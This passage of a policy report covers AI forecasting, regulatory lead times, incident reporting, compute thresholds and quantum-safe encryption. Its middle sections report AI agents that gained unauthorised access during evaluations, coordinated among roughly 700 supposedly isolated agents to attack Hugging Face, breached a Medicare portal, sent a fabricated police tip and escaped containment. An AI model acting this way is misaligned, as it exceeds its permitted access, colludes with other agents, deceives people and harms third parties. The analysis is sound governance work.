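The panel's median date for AGI, 2050, applies only if AGI arrives this century. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how likely it is that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. If that happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is some years after 2050. This calculation is approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

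### How the panel's early forecasts have turned out

The panel's forecasts for AI benchmarks have so far been too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time the panel's results came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

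A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so AI capabilities improved less than the scores suggest. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% might have a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

Experts also seem to have underestimated AI progress on other measures. Only 23% expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, but Epoch AI declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The longest known time horizon at that success rate was then 1.5 hours, and even doubling every seven months would take it to eight hours by autumn 2027. The forecast therefore implied a sharp slowdown, but the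 longest known horizon doubled within weeks, when METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview.

These all measure capability, where models have improved fastest. Most of the forecasts about electricity, jobs and companionship are for 2030 or later. The panel could turn out to have underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the speed of adoption, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

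Whether a forecast comes true can depend on the exact wording of the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

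Experts in the same survey also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The comparison between the two estimates is more useful than either number, because answers about rare disasters depend heavily on the format of the question. In an earlier study by the institute, people's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of unlikely events.

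### What the 23% for rapid progress means

The panel's most widely quoted figure caused a dispute. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance that the average expert gave it of happening.

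The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" is different from the probability that the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert sees a 30% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel chooses "rapid", and a 70% chance of slower progress that leads only 5% to choose it. The expert's average prediction for the vote is 30.5%, but the most likely vote is 5%, and the question does not make clear which to report. Another expert might be certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid". The two could give nearly the same answer while holding very different beliefs about AI.

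Critics also objected that even the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs, is ambitious. Respondents who expected slower progress had no lower option, and the choices may have biased everyone's answers upwards.

One of the institute's researchers, replying in a personal capacity, said that asking about the panel's future opinion gives a vague scenario a definite outcome, so the institute can reward accurate answers. The researcher still thought the result could be read as the probability that a scenario best matches reality. The reply also pointed out that "best match" lets people choose "slow" even if progress is slower than described, and that adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey.

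The Forecasting Research Institute nevertheless changed the wording of its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also corrected the announcement, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* that credits the blogger titotal with a full explanation of the error. The critics were right about the figure, and a regulator should not use 23% to calculate expected costs. The error does not affect questions that asked directly for a probability or a quantity.

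### Why short-range skill may not last ten years

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters disagreed with one another about the rest of the century, so regulators cannot determine which forecast for 2036 is right by finding the people who predict AI best over one year.

Early results also can't show which of two forecasters is right about growth, since both could have excellent records after one year. If one expects time horizons to double every four months and the other every seven, their predictions differ by a factor of about 1.6 after six months and about 7,000 after ten years.

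A forecaster can also do well over one year by assuming that the recent trend will continue. Success over ten years depends more on predicting when the trend will break, perhaps because of a new method, a war or a shortage of electricity, and one-year questions rarely test that skill.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Predictions about technology can change what people build. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies came to treat this as a schedule, and by 1994 their American trade association was using it to plan research. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with that pace.

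Forecasts of early AGI may help bring it about by attracting money and researchers, which makes some of the evidence circular. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies making the boldest predictions are often the ones investing most. A company may also invest because it fears a rival, regardless of when it expects AGI.

Forecasts can also prompt action that prevents what they predict. Suppose experts warn of a serious AI-assisted cyberattack by 2029, a government tightens security, and no attack happens. The warning looks wrong even if it was correct when the experts made it. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving two probabilities, one for a world with the new rule and one for a world without it. Only one of the two can be checked against what happens, but regulators need both to judge how much the rule would change the risk.

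### Which signals to rely on

Sarma and colleagues rate how consistent and independent six kinds of evidence are, but these ratings don't measure how well the evidence predicts a date.

| Signal | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High | More compute does not guarantee more capability |
| Investment | High | Investors can be wrong together |
| The general shift towards earlier AGI dates | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
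| Whether scaling laws continue to hold | Medium | New training methods could break them |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | No track record |
| Economic forecasts | Low | Nobody knows how quickly AI will spread |

The high rating for compute seems right, but the other two high ratings look too high. Forecasters read the same news and often know one another, and investors read the forecasts, so these signals are less independent than they appear. A regulator can reasonably use compute and investment to plan for the next two or three years, but should treat any AGI date as one point in a wide range.

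### What record would settle the question

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran forecasting tournaments and found that some people consistently predicted world events better than others. Sarma and colleagues want similar contests on AI milestones six to 24 months away, giving more weight to forecasters who do well. AI Digest already runs a yearly survey of this kind, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the 2025 results. Organisers should also enter a simple trend extrapolation in every contest, because experts who cannot beat it add little.

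Yearly contests can't show whether forecasters are also accurate a decade ahead. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. In 2030, researchers will be able to check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight.

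Regulators can check LEAP's adoption forecasts in the same year. If self-driving cars make far more than 20% of rideshare trips and AI assists far more than 18% of working hours, the panel will have underestimated adoption as well as capability, which would strengthen the case for planning around early dates. If capability is well ahead of the forecasts and adoption is well behind, Narayanan and Kapoor's account will look more plausible. If no group of forecasters has done better than a simple trend, regulators will have good reason to plan for several futures instead of looking for the right expert.

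## Whether regulators will have enough warning: the example of AI agents

Planning for several futures works only if regulators find out early which one they are in and can act in time. AI agents are a good test of both, because they became widely used while governments were still writing their AI rules. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Developers had designed half of the downloaded agents for unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer.

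### How long the EU's AI Act took

The table counts the months from the European Commission's proposal to each later step.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the act | 0 |
| December 2022 | National governments add general-purpose AI to their version | 20 |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adds duties for the models behind such AI | 26 |
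| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main points | 32 |
| August 2024 | The act enters into force | 40 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 64 |
| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk uses begin | 80 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin | 88 |

In 2021, the Commission sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as screening job applicants. A model that can do many different tasks has no single intended use. National governments noticed this gap and began drafting provisions on general-purpose AI in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. Even with that early start, the EU could not enforce any rules on such models until August 2026.

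Half of the 64 months came after negotiators had reached their deal. Lawyers and translators had to finish the text, companies had a year to prepare, and the Commission had to wait another year before it could impose fines. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) adds that models on the market before August 2025 have an extra transition period. Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared four months before enforcement began, had a time horizon at least 270 times as long as that of GPT-4, the best-known model at the time of the deal.

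The EU's AI Act has no section on agents, but an agent's developer may have duties under it because the underlying model is general-purpose or because the agent does a high-risk job. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

The law that postponed them took eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026, and entered into force six days before the first deadline. EU institutions can evidently move quickly when a change is narrow and a date is close. But it is probably easier to agree to delay a burden than to impose one, so a new rule could take longer.

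American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect in January 2026, although the governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, nineteen months after the legislature passed it. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). These laws mostly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so they depend less on new technical standards.

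### What agents change for a regulator

Suppose a shop asks its AI agent to find out what competitors charge, and the agent breaks into a rival's private price list. One company trained the model, another wrote the software that lets it use the web, the shop deployed it, and an employee typed the instruction. None of them asked for a break-in. The main American computer-crime law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission, so Fischer and Presta conclude that there is no clearly responsible party when an AI system acts by itself.

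Civil law may give the rival a better chance of compensation, but it also has gaps. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave the customer wrong information about fares. That customer was dealing directly with the airline, but the rival in the example has no contract with anyone involved. New EU product-liability rules cover software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under them, so a company could not claim if an agent broke into its server.

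Testing before release is also less informative for agents. If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without doing anything dangerous, its true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, customers who ran the agent a million times a day would see about 3,000 dangerous acts a day. A tester would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in a million runs. Customers can also connect an agent to a bank account or give it instructions that nobody tried in the tests.

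Testing an AI agent can itself cause harm. In three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during evaluations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. It is hard to know what the models would have done if they had been told the targets were real. A regulator who inspected only finished products would not have seen these cases.

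Another difficulty is that agents may behave well alone but badly together. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. A group of 1,200 contains about 719,000 pairs, so nobody could test every pair, let alone every larger group.

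Financial regulators have faced a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points, and the index recovered most of the loss within the hour. Five weeks later, American regulators approved rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. They could respond quickly because they already had authority over the exchanges and access to trading records, whereas few AI regulators have comparable powers or data.

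### What British regulators foresaw

Some regulators did look ahead. In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data-protection law, published a report on agents with four scenarios for the following few years. The scenarios combine high or low capability with high or low adoption. One covers very capable agents that few organisations use, the combination missing from the Government Office for Science's latest scenarios.

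In its report, the ICO considers how existing law applies to agents. Data-protection law generally requires an organisation to specify why it is collecting personal data. An agent that plans a family holiday might need passport details, medical needs and a relative's calendar, and nobody can list in advance everything it will do with them. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for how the agents they use handle personal data.

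The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also began a review in January of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, including through agents that act for customers. If a million customers' agents each moved £5,000 out of the same bank in one morning, the bank would lose £5 billion in deposits and its managers would have little time to respond. In the same month, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI and called for stress tests that include it.

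This work should help with agents that banks and shops offer to the public. Regulators had predicted the technology fairly well, but they focused mostly on deployed agents, while the incidents that alarmed governments later in 2026 involved agents that developers were still training or testing.

### How late the warnings came

The attack on Hugging Face came to light quickly. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* dates its start to 9 July, during an OpenAI evaluation, while OpenAI's technical report dates the attack itself to 11–13 July. Hugging Face, a technology company with good records of activity on its systems, disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI later notified EU authorities.

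The breach of an Australian government website took much longer to discover. An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model had been asked to research medical spending, and it gained access to non-public data in a Medicare statistics portal. The table is based on documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
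|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |

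OpenAI had sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. He said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first.

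OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review old training incidents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review to search about 50 petabytes of data, and had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. A smaller developer might not be able to afford such a search, and might not start one without an embarrassing public failure.

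Other companies were also slow to detect or confirm incidents. TechRadar reports that an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July and that nobody detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The writer, who co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, counts more than 80 incidents, while the four largest developers disclosed about 30 between July and October.

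A strict reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of recording it, Australia would have known by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because reporting deadlines usually run from discovery. Regulators would gain more time by requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep records that make incidents easier to find.

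These delays also affect triggers, since late notice adds to a rule's lead time. If agents' time horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 60% in 83 days, the time between the breach and OpenAI's email.

### What governments did next

The EU had the strongest powers, but the Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after gaining the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring. In October, the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests on these subjects to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntarily disclosed documents it had found insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's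 *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

Whether the act applies is less clear, because it largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Companies may well challenge this interpretation in court. By mid-October, the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

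Lawyers also disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Herbosch (2026) considers it reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warns that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches in that definition, but the guidance is not binding.

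American state laws define reportable incidents even more narrowly. California's law, the first in the United States written for such incidents, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. But under California's law, losing control of a model generally counts only if it causes death or injury, and the other two states use essentially the same definition. The Hugging Face attack was the most widely discussed AI incident of the year, but California officials said it did not meet their threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Developers therefore had no duty to report it under California's law.

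The US government responded within weeks, mostly without creating new legal duties. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during testing. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing the reporting process. The day after that appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). No federal law clearly requires a company to report when its agents escape containment.

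Australia ordered a rapid review on 24 September and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, 144 days after the breach. It plans an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and it is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Federal Police have not opened an investigation into OpenAI, because nobody has formally reported a crime.

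Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described reporting as mandatory under the plan. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the recommendation is weaker, asking the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government intends to introduce its bill in 2027, so for now companies can choose whether to report. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to Parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty.

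Britain has even further to go. In November, a House of Commons committee listed ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of controls on how developers use models internally. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

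### Whether small failures will come first

People who expect gradual change can point to 2026 as a success. Agents caused fairly minor incidents before any catastrophe, and governments and companies responded. Albanese said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor, and Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI now says it will notify victims immediately, even with partial information, and it has increased the share of its computing power devoted to making models behave as intended, to a "low double-digit percentage". If later failures become more serious gradually, regulators will have several chances to correct their rules.

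This reading has two weaknesses. Nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed, and more capable agents may leave fewer traces, so reports could fall even as the danger grows. For example, if observers notice 80% of 100 incidents in one year and 20% of 400 in a later year, they will count 80 both times, even though the true number has quadrupled.

The other weakness matters more to people who expect a fast takeoff, because they worry mainly about AI speeding up AI research inside a laboratory. A model can do this well without breaking into anything, so a regulator could receive an honest report of every incident and still miss the most important change. Sarma and colleagues think laboratories are best placed to measure how much of their research AI has automated, and that estimates by outsiders would be "far less reliable". They also expect companies to be reluctant to share these figures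 with competitors or regulators unless other companies do the same.

The 2026 incidents fit both views. They were small and left governments time to act, as the gradual view predicts. But several began with internal models, and the authorities often learned of them from the developer, weeks or months late. If a dangerous capability can do most of its damage within 83 days, a similar delay would leave no time to respond.

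### Reporting duties that would test the two views

Governments could learn which view is closer to the truth by asking for the right information. Three kinds of report would be especially useful.

| What developers report | If change is gradual | If the decisive gains are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses, including those during training and internal use | Many appear well before serious harm | Few appear before a serious failure |
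| Scores of internal models and the dates they finished training | Public models stay close behind | The gap between internal and public models widens |
| Share of AI research that AI does, and how often people must correct it | The share rises slowly and people still correct much of the work | The share rises quickly and people correct little of it |

GovAI recommends the first of these duties. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on which data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Such protection could let a careless company escape punishment. But the search that uncovered the Medicare breach was voluntary, and a company that expects to be prosecuted may search less thoroughly.

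The second and third duties would require access to information that companies treat as secret. California already requires limited disclosure of this kind. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries can describe a danger before a product exists, but they cover only what the company chose to assess. To compare companies, a regulator would need them all to run the same tests and define "AI research" the same way.

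Regulators should also estimate how many incidents developers miss. Suppose a developer searches its records and finds 60 incidents. An outside auditor independently searches the same records and finds 50, including 30 that the developer also found. The developer found 60% of the auditor's incidents, so its 60 incidents are probably about 60% of the total, or about 100 incidents. Together, the two searches found 80 different incidents, leaving about 20 that neither found. If some incidents are hard for everyone to detect, the true number is higher.

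Even good reporting by large developers would miss some agents. In June, as Matias and Zhang describe, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a criminal ran such a worm, no developer would be watching it or have a duty to report it. Independent reports from victims, security firms and researchers would be more useful in that case, and regulators could also compare them with the companies' accounts.

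Someone also has to read the reports. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email, and the national cyber officials heard about the breach a week later. A regulator could shorten such delays cheaply with one staffed reporting channel and a list of officials to call. It would also need frequent reports on capabilities. Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow eightfold between yearly reports and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones.

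## Whether rules survive new kinds of computing

Most laws on frontier AI decide which developers have reporting duties by how much computing they used to train a model. If developers find another way to build capable AI, these laws could miss the systems that worry regulators most. Governments face a related problem with quantum computers. They have set deadlines for replacing much of the world's encryption, although nobody knows when a machine that can break it will exist.

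### Why regulators count training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. A 2023 executive order on federal reporting used the same threshold until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

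Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) multiplied by the number of tokens the model learns from. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so Meta used an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. That is above the European threshold and below the American one. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, months before anyone can test the finished model.

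Scaling laws made compute a reasonable proxy for capability. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that people can measure compute, detect it and deny it to others, and that only a few companies make the chips. But companies do not always disclose or even track exactly how much compute they use.

### How the line moves and how many models cross it

The Commission can use its delegated powers to raise or lower the EU threshold, whereas California's legislature would have to pass a new law to change its own. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no such risk.

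The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute available for AI and assumed that developers would keep dividing their training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Public models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
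|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models the laws will cover may differ from the forecast. Some developers will never offer their models in Europe, while companies that modify someone else's model may have duties of their own. The data also include only notable models, so the true number above each threshold could be higher.

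Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, few enough for a small agency to examine. But the largest run of 2023 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and if that figure grew fourfold every year, the largest run of 2028 would use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. The threshold would then be a tenth of that, or about 500 times the EU's current threshold. A moving threshold might suit dangers that fade as defenders catch up, such as new hacking techniques. It would work poorly for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one is no safer after a rival trains a larger model.

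### How capable models can stay below the line

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^25 FLOP about 27 months from now.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has shown how much a company can do below the EU's compute threshold. In January 2025, its R1 model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training that earlier model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

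Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, also weakens the link between training compute and capability. The small model can keep much of the larger one's performance without the developer repeating the original training run. A regulator could add the larger model's compute to the small model's total, but then many harmless small models would exceed the threshold because their developers had used a few chatbot answers as training data.

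A model can also do more computing each time someone uses it. It might write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. As a rough measure of capability, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding the logarithms of training compute and run-time compute, with a weight on each. One version is:

Score = log₁₀(T) + w × log₁₀(R)

Here T is training compute, R is run-time compute relative to an ordinary answer, and w is the weight on run-time compute. Suppose one model took 10^24 FLOP to train and another took 10^26. If w is 1, the smaller model needs 100 times as much run-time compute to match the larger one's ordinary answers. If w is 0.5, it needs 10,000 times as much. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the better answer costs $1 in the first case and $100 in the second. Few people would pay $100 for a chatbot's reply, but a criminal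 might pay that much for a way to break into a bank.

This substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times its usual run-time compute, although developers are quickly getting better at using large multiples. The paper suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy run-time compute. That seems more practical than counting run-time compute directly, because users decide how much to use after the model's release and the total would mostly measure the model's popularity.

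Lawmakers have not adopted anything like this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and found that none covered run-time compute.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Critics and defenders of compute thresholds disagree less than they appear to. Ansari describes the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Pistillo and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to thresholds, accept that regulators also need capability tests and monitoring after release. Ansari thinks thresholds are a useful "pre-screen" but cannot be the whole system.

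A compute threshold lets the regulator ignore thousands of developers and spend its time testing a few dozen models. Training above 10^25 FLOP takes millions of dollars' worth of chip time, so no student or small business exceeds that threshold by accident.

A compute threshold used as a first filter should err towards catching too many models, because a dangerous model it misses may never be examined, whereas catching a harmless one makes the developer pay for an unnecessary evaluation. No single threshold can work for ten years, because regulators would need to raise it to keep the list of covered models short as training runs grow, but lower it to keep catching equally capable models as training becomes more efficient.

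Regulators could use other tests of who is covered:

| What brings a developer under the rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known before training starts | Misses efficient and distilled models |
| Results of capability tests | Measure the danger more directly | Arrive late, and a model may behave differently when tested |
| The company's revenue or research spending | Can cover all its models, including internal ones | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |
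| Use of large cloud services | Can cover computing at run time | Misses people who run models on their own machines |

California already combines two of these. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that pass the compute line and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Requiring both keeps the burden off start-ups, but it also lets a developer escape the duties by staying below either threshold. A law that applied when a developer met any one of several conditions would be harder to avoid, but it would cover more harmless companies.

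Controls applied while a model is running also have gaps. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models and found that the basic technology for fifteen was in commercial use. None was adequate against a powerful state running the model itself.

### Neuromorphic and photonic chips

New chips could make the count ambiguous. Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of brain cells, which do little until a signal arrives. Photonic chips do some calculations with light instead of electric current. Developers still train the leading models on conventional digital chips, which these alternatives may never replace.

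If developers began training models on new kinds of hardware, a regulator would first have to decide what to count. The EU's AI Act defines a floating-point operation by the way digital computers represent numbers, and California counts integer operations as well. A photonic chip can multiply by changing the brightness of a light beam, so a developer could argue that a very large training run had used almost no FLOP. An agency could address this by publishing conversion rates for new chips, if the law allowed it.

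New kinds of computing might make AI developers harder for regulators to find. A chip that used far less electricity would let a company train a large model without a conspicuous data centre. Different factories might make it, which would weaken export controls aimed at today's suppliers. Efficient chips could also let phones and robots run capable agents that no cloud provider could monitor. Capability tests would still work in all these cases, provided the regulator knew whom to test.

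### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a connection that other people can read. It protects web browsing, company networks and software updates. According to Mondaq's *Preparing For Post-quantum Encryption*, a capable quantum computer could break the three main systems, RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves.

RSA works because multiplying is much easier than factoring. Anyone can multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, but no existing computer can find the two factors of a 617-digit product like those used in RSA-2048, a common version. The best conventional attack on RSA-2048 would take about 2^112 operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about 160 million years. In 1994, the mathematician Peter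 Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer factor such numbers far faster.

Some of the danger exists already, because a spy can copy encrypted messages today, store them, and read them once a suitable machine exists. This tactic is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are using it, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

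### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple way to tell whether an organisation still has time. Let X be the number of years its data must stay secret, Y the number of years it needs to replace its encryption, and Z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old system. The organisation is already late if:

X + Y > Z

Suppose a health service must keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 8 years to switch to new encryption, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption will arrive in 15 years. The last records protected by the old encryption must stay secret until 18 years from now, so the service should have started switching three years ago.

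If the migration starts at the end of 2026, it finishes at the end of 2034. The machine arrives at the end of 2041. Anything the health service sends under the old encryption after the end of 2031 should still be secret at that point, so a spy who has stored it gets three years' worth of records too early. Finishing the migration in five years would remove the problem. Other arrival dates give different results:

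| Years until the machine arrives | X + Y − Z | Records exposed too early |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | Everything sent during the migration |
| 15 | 3 | The last three years' worth |
| 20 | −2 | None |

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, usually don't need to be kept secret, so X is roughly zero. The organisation mainly has to finish replacing them before the machine arrives, which is a good reason to replace encryption keys first.

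Expert estimates of Z vary widely. Mosca and Marco Piani surveyed 32 specialists in 2024 and put the average chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at between roughly one in five and one in three, depending on how they interpreted the answers. The health service does not need a more precise estimate to decide, because even a one-in-five chance of exposing eight years of records is probably enough reason to start.

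### The deadlines

The replacement, called post-quantum cryptography, runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that researchers believe quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. The US standards agency NIST published three standards in August 2024. Governments then set dates for adopting them.

| Government | First stage | Most important systems | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
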